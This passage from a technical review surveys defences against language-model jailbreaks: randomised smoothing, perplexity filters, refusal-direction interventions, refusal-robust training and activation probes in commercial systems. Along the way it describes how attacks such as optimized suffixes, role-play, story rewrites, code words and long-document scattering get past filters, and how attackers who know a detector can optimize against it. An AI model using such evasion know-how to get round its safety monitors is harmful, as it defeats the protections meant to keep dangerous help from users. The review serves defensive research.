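Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed a defence that makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a small percentage of the characters in each at random. The model answers every copy, an automatic judge decides which replies are jailbroken, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the defence succeeds with probability

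$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With nine copies, the defense succeeds 98% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.8, but only 27% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.4. The vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only if random changes usually break the attack.

Randomly replacing characters in several copies of a prompt usually stopped GCG suffixes from working. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six altered copies, both rates fell below 1%.

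This defense requires $N$ times as many queries and loses some accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues could avoid much of this loss by using the altered copies only to detect attacks, and answering the original prompt when they found none. On a test of instruction-following, this variant did as well as the undefended model.

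### Why are optimized strings so fragile?

The search scores one exact string at a time, and the usual loss doesn't reward strings that still work after small changes, so the search can settle on one that doesn't. Changing a single letter can also change how the text splits into tokens, which replaces several embeddings at once. Ordinary requests tend to tolerate errors better because they are more redundant and models have seen many misspelled sentences in training.

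Rakotonirina and colleagues found many filler tokens, but a string can be fragile even if most of its tokens are fillers. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens of five characters each, and only five tokens are essential. If ten of the 100 characters change at random, all five essential tokens stay intact only about 5% of the time.

The token-splitting test gives more direct evidence about the cause. It changed no characters, but it eliminated about a third of the suffixes' successes on Vicuna, while compliance with plain requests rose from 6% to 11%. The effect therefore depended partly on particular tokens, as one would expect if the search had exploited quirks of the model's token vocabulary. But more than half of the successes remained, so dependence on exact tokens can't fully explain the effect.

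Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that suffixes lose their effect gradually as more of their characters change. When they replaced a run of neighbouring characters in suffixes for Llama 2, the fitted success rate fell from about 21% with no changes to 10% after ten, and levelled off near 4%. Robey and colleagues had based a mathematical guarantee on the assumption that a suffix always fails once some fixed number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra proposed a weaker guarantee that allows a small chance that the suffix still works, which a developer has to estimate for each model and type of attack.

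### Ordinary text can look strange

Perplexity measures whether a text is predictable, which is different from whether it is harmful or even whether it makes sense. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexities of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

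Reversing the meaning less than doubled the score, while adding one letter multiplied it by more than seven. Alon and Kamfonas found that the best simple threshold for catching GCG prompts was about 1,000, which would also block the sentence with the typo.

The ordinary prompts that scored high included program code, mathematical expressions, unusual symbols and words in languages other than English. Serial numbers and passwords should score high too, since nobody can predict the next character. Text that one model has compressed for another, such as BabelTele, also scores high.

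*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) tested a filter based on the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but split unfamiliar text into short pieces. In one example, a passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple letter substitution, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. A threshold between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the tokenizer, distinguished encoded English from normal English with over 99% accuracy. Language poses a particular problem for filters because they may flag a whole group of users for the language they write in.

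The measure became much less reliable for languages such as Chinese and Arabic, and the researchers had to add a second tokenizer to recognise those scripts. They also tested only encoded text. An optimized string is built from vocabulary entries, many of them long, so its average entry length may look normal.

Harmful requests can also be written in fluent language. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such requests on six open models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. A perplexity filter flagged none in 3,000 checks, and random perturbation gave no protection on average.

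### The case for using filters anyway

A filter can be worth having even if it misses some attacks. A basic perplexity filter needs only the text and a small scoring model, so it can protect a commercial system whose weights and activations are secret. It adds little delay, and developers can install it without retraining anything.

Filtering also requires the attacker's string to be probable enough to pass, as well as effective. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that GCG struggled to produce strings that met both conditions, but the added condition is no longer a large obstacle. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a filter based on how often short sequences of tokens occur, which takes little compute and passes almost all ordinary text. Attacks that took this filter into account were, on average, only modestly less successful.

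Robey and colleagues make a similar argument based on query counts. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while their defence needs at most about 20 to answer a prompt. This comparison overstates the defence's advantage, because an attacker can reuse a suffix but the defender must run the extra queries on every request, including harmless ones. At 20 queries per request, the defender matches the attacker's total after 12,800 requests.

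Filters may be most useful for choosing which prompts to check more closely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran their detector before Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and took about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, the detector let 42% of the prompts skip the first version of Llama Guard. The combined system had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard alone. A windowed perplexity filter in the same role avoided 18% of the calls at nearly the same accuracy. The harmless prompts in this stream had unusually high perplexity, so the reduction in calls could be different on everyday traffic.

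## Can a defence that reads the model's internal state do better?

A text filter can miss a harmful request in fluent English and block a harmless one full of odd symbols. A developer with access to a model's activations can intervene where a string takes effect, and each explanation of why optimized strings work suggests a different intervention. If a suffix crowds out the request, the developer can reduce the suffix's contribution. If it suppresses refusal, the developer can monitor the refusal signal, restore it, or train the model to refuse without it. If it exploits interference between features, the developer has to change the model's representations.

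### Turning down the largest contributions

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* describes a defence based on its finding that suffixes dominate the template tokens. The defence takes everything that attention heads copy from the user's text to the template tokens, ranks these contributions by attention weight, and shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size. It needs no training, and it doesn't have to detect or locate a suffix.

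In the earlier two-dimensional example, the request contributed $(1, 0)$, the suffix $(3, 1)$ and the template $(0, 1)$, which gave the suffix a share of 0.7. If the defence shrank the suffix's whole contribution to $(0.3, 0.1)$, its share would fall to 0.17, and the request's share would rise from 0.2 to 0.45.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on about 1,500 GCG prompts, about 60% of which worked without it. They also measured ordinary performance with AlpacaEval and with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

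| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The defence lowered scores by about two points or less, so it is unlikely to work merely by damaging the model, which Kwon found can also cause refusals. The replies changed more than would be expected from the scores. Their average similarity to the originals was between 0.55 and 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The defence was least effective on the largest of the three models. The researchers tested it only on GCG prompts, so its effect on readable jailbreaks is unknown.

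### Restoring the refusal signal

The 2024 experiment on Qwen 1.8B didn't restore the refusal signal with the suffix still in place. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, ran that test on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They took prompts from four kinds of attack, including GCG, that had succeeded. They then reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the same requests without the attack:

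$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h + \bar r_{\text{harm}}.$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{harm}}$ is that average component. The change made all four kinds of attack largely ineffective, and the researchers saw no loss in the quality of the models' writing.

This shows that the attacks depend on a low refusal reading, but it doesn't show that they work only by lowering it. In the earlier example with $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6)$, harmful requests had an average projection of 7.8. Suppose a suffix has moved a harmful request to $(3, 1)$, which has a projection of 3. Restoring the average projection moves the request to $(6.84, 3.88)$, and the model refuses. But a harmless request at $(3, 1)$ would move to the same point, so the model would refuse that too. Restoring the signal can block an attack however the attack works, because a strong enough refusal signal makes a model refuse almost anything.

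A practical defence therefore needs a way to choose which prompts to treat. Bosco and Srinivasan built one for Falcon-Mamba, the language model without attention. A linear probe scores each prompt once for harm. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system adds the refusal direction to the outputs of selected layers throughout the reply.

| Attack on Falcon-Mamba | Success without defence | Success with defence |
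|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection (an agreeable opening for the reply) | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |
| GCG suffix | 22.0% | 6.0% |

A perplexity filter did not change the success rates of the three readable attacks. Role-play also succeeded 30.0% of the time when the researchers added the refusal direction to every prompt, so missed detections don't explain the weak result on role-play. That result fits Zhong and Li's proposal that a persona can stop a model from expressing a refusal that it still computes. Suppressing a persona direction as well lowered the rate to 17.5%, but this did not work on two models of other designs.

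The detector mainly reduced refusals of harmless prompts. Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous when the refusal direction was always added, but 12% with the detector, the same as the undefended model. However, those prompts came from the same distribution as the detector's training data. The detector raised false alarms on 21% of OR-Bench-hard, a separate collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

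Bosco and Srinivasan also found that the system did no better than a much simpler one that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. The detector provides the protection, although adding the refusal direction is useful evidence about what controls refusal.

### Readings that fit neither group

A detector can also use the refusal direction. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, rebuilt an earlier detector that relied on single layers. Their version measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at the last five token positions in each of three layers, which gives 15 readings. It then compares these readings with those from ordinary harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones, and treats a prompt that resembles neither as suspicious.

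The measure of resemblance is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each reading normally varies and which readings vary together. If $f$ is the list of readings, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of one group, the distance to that group is

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}.$$

Suppose there are only two readings, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Harmless prompts average $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones $(0.6, 0.6)$. A jailbreak at $(0.3, 0.3)$ is 4.2 standard deviations from both averages. A detector that only looked for high readings might miss it, but one that measured its distance from both groups could flag it.

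Derya and Sunar calibrated the detector on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught all 164 prompts they had optimized to evade the earlier detector. At 1%, it caught 133 (81%). It also caught 88% of standard GCG prompts at the 5% setting, but only 58% of PAIR's fluently reworded requests.

The detector caught every harmful request written in Zulu or in Base64, a simple text encoding. But the test didn't show whether it would also flag harmless requests in Zulu, because the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of English instructions. A harmless Zulu request might also resemble neither group, in which case the detector would flag people for the language they write in, as some filters do.

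### Training a model to refuse without the signal

Another approach is to make the model less dependent on the refusal direction. In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from the activations in some of the training runs. In those runs, a model has to use other information to refuse. The researchers recalculated the direction every four training steps because it changes as the model learns. They also trained the model on harmless requests with the direction left intact, to keep it helpful. The finished model runs without any edits to its activations.

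The table compares ReFAT with other kinds of safety training. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes through the model for each step of ordinary training.

| Training | GCG success, Llama-3-8B | GCG success, Mistral-7B | GCG success, Gemma-7B | Runs (forward / backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% | – |
| Refusal examples only | 28.3% | 57.5% | 54.7% | 1 / 1 |
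| R2D2 (trains on GCG prompts) | 22.5% | 22.7% | – | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT (trains on altered embeddings) | 11.8% | 19.9% | 14.9% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 16.6% | 11.6% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT gave protection similar to CAT's for much less computation. Models trained with it scored within a point of the original models on MMLU. The two methods differed most clearly against an attack that removes the refusal direction from a model's activations. On Gemma-7B, this attack succeeded 92.8% of the time without added training, 64.4% with CAT and 18.8% with ReFAT. ReFAT had trained the model on almost exactly that attack, so its advantage here is little evidence of how it would handle a new one.

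Some GCG suffixes still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. They often made it reply in another language, such as Italian, or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues suspect that their refusal direction didn't cover such cases because they computed it from a narrow set of instructions. But Wang et al. found that refusal directions work across languages, so the problem may instead be that the model learned to refuse without the direction only in the kind of English used in training.

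*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) extends the idea with DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random layers and token positions. It also trains the model on replies that start with harmful text and then turn to a refusal, much as Qi and colleagues did.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that protecting one direction still leaves a single point of failure. Wollschläger and colleagues had found several refusal directions in ordinary models, but removing just one is often enough to stop refusal, so the others don't serve as backups. Coalson and Hong's method tries to create real backups. It finds a refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the new direction that the model has come to rely on, removes both, and repeats the process. After $k$ rounds, the activation during training on harmful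 requests is

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that together cover all the directions found so far.

Across five models and six kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6%, while the models answered 88.5% of harmless test prompts. The second number matters because a model can become hard to attack by refusing too much. For example, training Llama-2-7B on refusals alone lowered average attack success from 14.2% to 2.2%, but it also lowered the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model answered from 72% to 30%.

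### What would reducing interference cost?

If an attacker can combine small overlaps among many features, protecting a few refusal directions isn't enough. The network would need either more dimensions or fewer features.

The typical overlap between directions shrinks only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. Llama 3 8B would need 16,384 instead of 4,096. If the height and width of its weight matrices also grew fourfold, the model would have about 16 times as many weights.

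In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. If it did the same in a language model, the model might lose knowledge or skills that it rarely uses, and the loss could easily go unnoticed on a general test such as MMLU.

R2D2, which searches for new adversarial prompts during training, is the closest of these methods to standard adversarial training for images. It needs thousands of extra runs, and in the comparison by Yu and colleagues it also lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score from 58.9% to 57.2%. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 80.0%. These losses came from protecting one behaviour, and protecting every behaviour an attacker might choose would presumably cause larger ones. It is also unclear whether any of these methods reduces interference in language models, since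 a model could become more cautious while its features overlap as much as before.

### Probes in commercial systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed probes for their commercial models. The probes are built to detect dangerous subject matter, whatever method the user has tried, rather than to recognise adversarial suffixes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a long document or by having the model reply in code words. The researchers therefore switched to a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This was more reliable but took 50% more compute, so they added first stages that need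 less compute.

In the final design, a linear probe monitors every conversation as the model writes. At token $t$, it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers, $w$ and $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The system averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

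If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of tests on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of those flags would be correct, so the share of traffic flagged by mistake must be below 0.05%.

| Anthropic system | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | Traffic refused |
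|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The second stage makes a probe practical even if it raises false alarms fairly often. A 5% false-positive rate, like that of Derya and Sunar's detector, would be intolerable if every alarm led to a refusal, but it is manageable if an alarm only leads to another check.

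In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the prompt. Long prompts were the main difficulty, because Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens and a harmful request may take up only a few of them. The findings informed the probes now used in Gemini.

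Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score 8 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is 0.8, which a threshold of zero would catch. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1. One solution is to average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average, which is 8 in both cases. But a long prompt contains many more runs, and each is another chance for a false alarm. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

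The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses short runs of tokens but gives some tokens more weight than others. The table compares it with simple averaging and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| | Simple average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
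| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts the probes were unsure about gave a lower overall error than using Flash for every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

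The false-alarm rates are much higher than Anthropic's refusal rate, but the two aren't directly comparable. Requests for help with an attack often resemble legitimate security work, and the table shows the probe without a second stage.

### Is a probe more than a filter?

A detector that reads activations may still be picking up only on wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of harmless ones. The probes scored at least 98% on new examples from the same sets but often failed on other collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on one new set of harmful requests and 41.7% on another. In the worst cases, probes on larger models detected almost none of the harmful requests.

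A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original sets. This doesn't prove that the probes also relied on wording, because two classifiers can succeed for different reasons. In a more convincing experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the dangerous content of the harmful requests with something innocent, such as baking bread, but kept the sentence structure. The Llama probe correctly labelled only 20.6% of these new requests as harmless. When they reworded the same innocent requests, the probe got 96.0% right. It had evidently learned how harmful requests in that dataset were usually phrased.

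Bosco and Srinivasan found a similar problem with jailbreak templates. For several models, detectors trained only on plain requests flagged every harmless request inside a jailbreak template. Adding such examples to the training data solved this in all but one case. Kramár and colleagues took the same precaution by training their probes on harmless security questions, but their selected probe still flagged those questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests.

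A probe can also detect harm accurately without reading anything that controls the model's behaviour. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harm almost perfectly from a quantity that sets how strongly each token changes the model's running state, but holding that quantity constant left refusal unchanged. The direction that detected harm best also didn't control refusal when they amplified it, whereas the difference in means did. A detector that relies on such a signal may stop working on a new kind of input if the signal no longer accompanies the behaviour.

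Probes seem to add something to text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's mistakes overlapped less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' mistakes did with each other, and that combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. The activations may contain information that the text classifiers miss. But a linear probe is also a different kind of classifier, trained differently, which could make its errors more independent even without better information. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it too may have relied partly on subject matter.

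Anthropic's system can be useful without identifying the cause of a jailbreak. A suffix might suppress refusal, exploit interference or do something nobody has described, but if the reply contains dangerous instructions, a monitor that reads the reply has a chance to catch them. That makes it a better safeguard than a filter that looks for strange strings, but it can't explain how a string worked or predict which others will work.

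### What if the attacker knows about the defence?

An attacker who knows how a detector works can optimize inputs against it, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of such attacks. Their test with requests rewritten as stories doesn't directly measure resistance to these attacks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test their attention defence against such attacks either, since they used suffixes made for the undefended models.

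Derya and Sunar gave their attackers full knowledge of the detector, and the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests, using about 13 times the usual number of search steps. They attribute the low rate to a conflict between suppressing refusal and resembling a harmless prompt. But harmless prompts don't trigger refusal either, so in principle an input could do both. The difficulty may come from matching all 15 readings at once, and a better search method could make that easier. The 7% figure also comes from a single model.

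The same defence can work better on one model than on another. On Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan's detector flagged all 100 prompts optimized against it, and only 1% succeeded. On a transformer, attackers who took the defence into account raised their success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%.

Anthropic's system has had the longest test against people who could adjust their attacks as they went. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability. An attack counted as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and nobody found one that worked on all eight. The version with two text classifiers had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. The rate per attempt is lower with the probe, but one vulnerability is too few to establish an improvement. If the true rate were unchanged, there would still be about a 50% chance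 of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts.

These testers also had to learn about the system from its responses, whereas the attackers in the academic studies could use the model's weights to guide a search. Keeping the weights and the probe private makes that kind of search much harder, but it doesn't rule out other automated methods. Expert testers outside the bounty programme attacked the version with two text classifiers and, with substantial effort, used automated tools to find attacks that worked across all the target questions.
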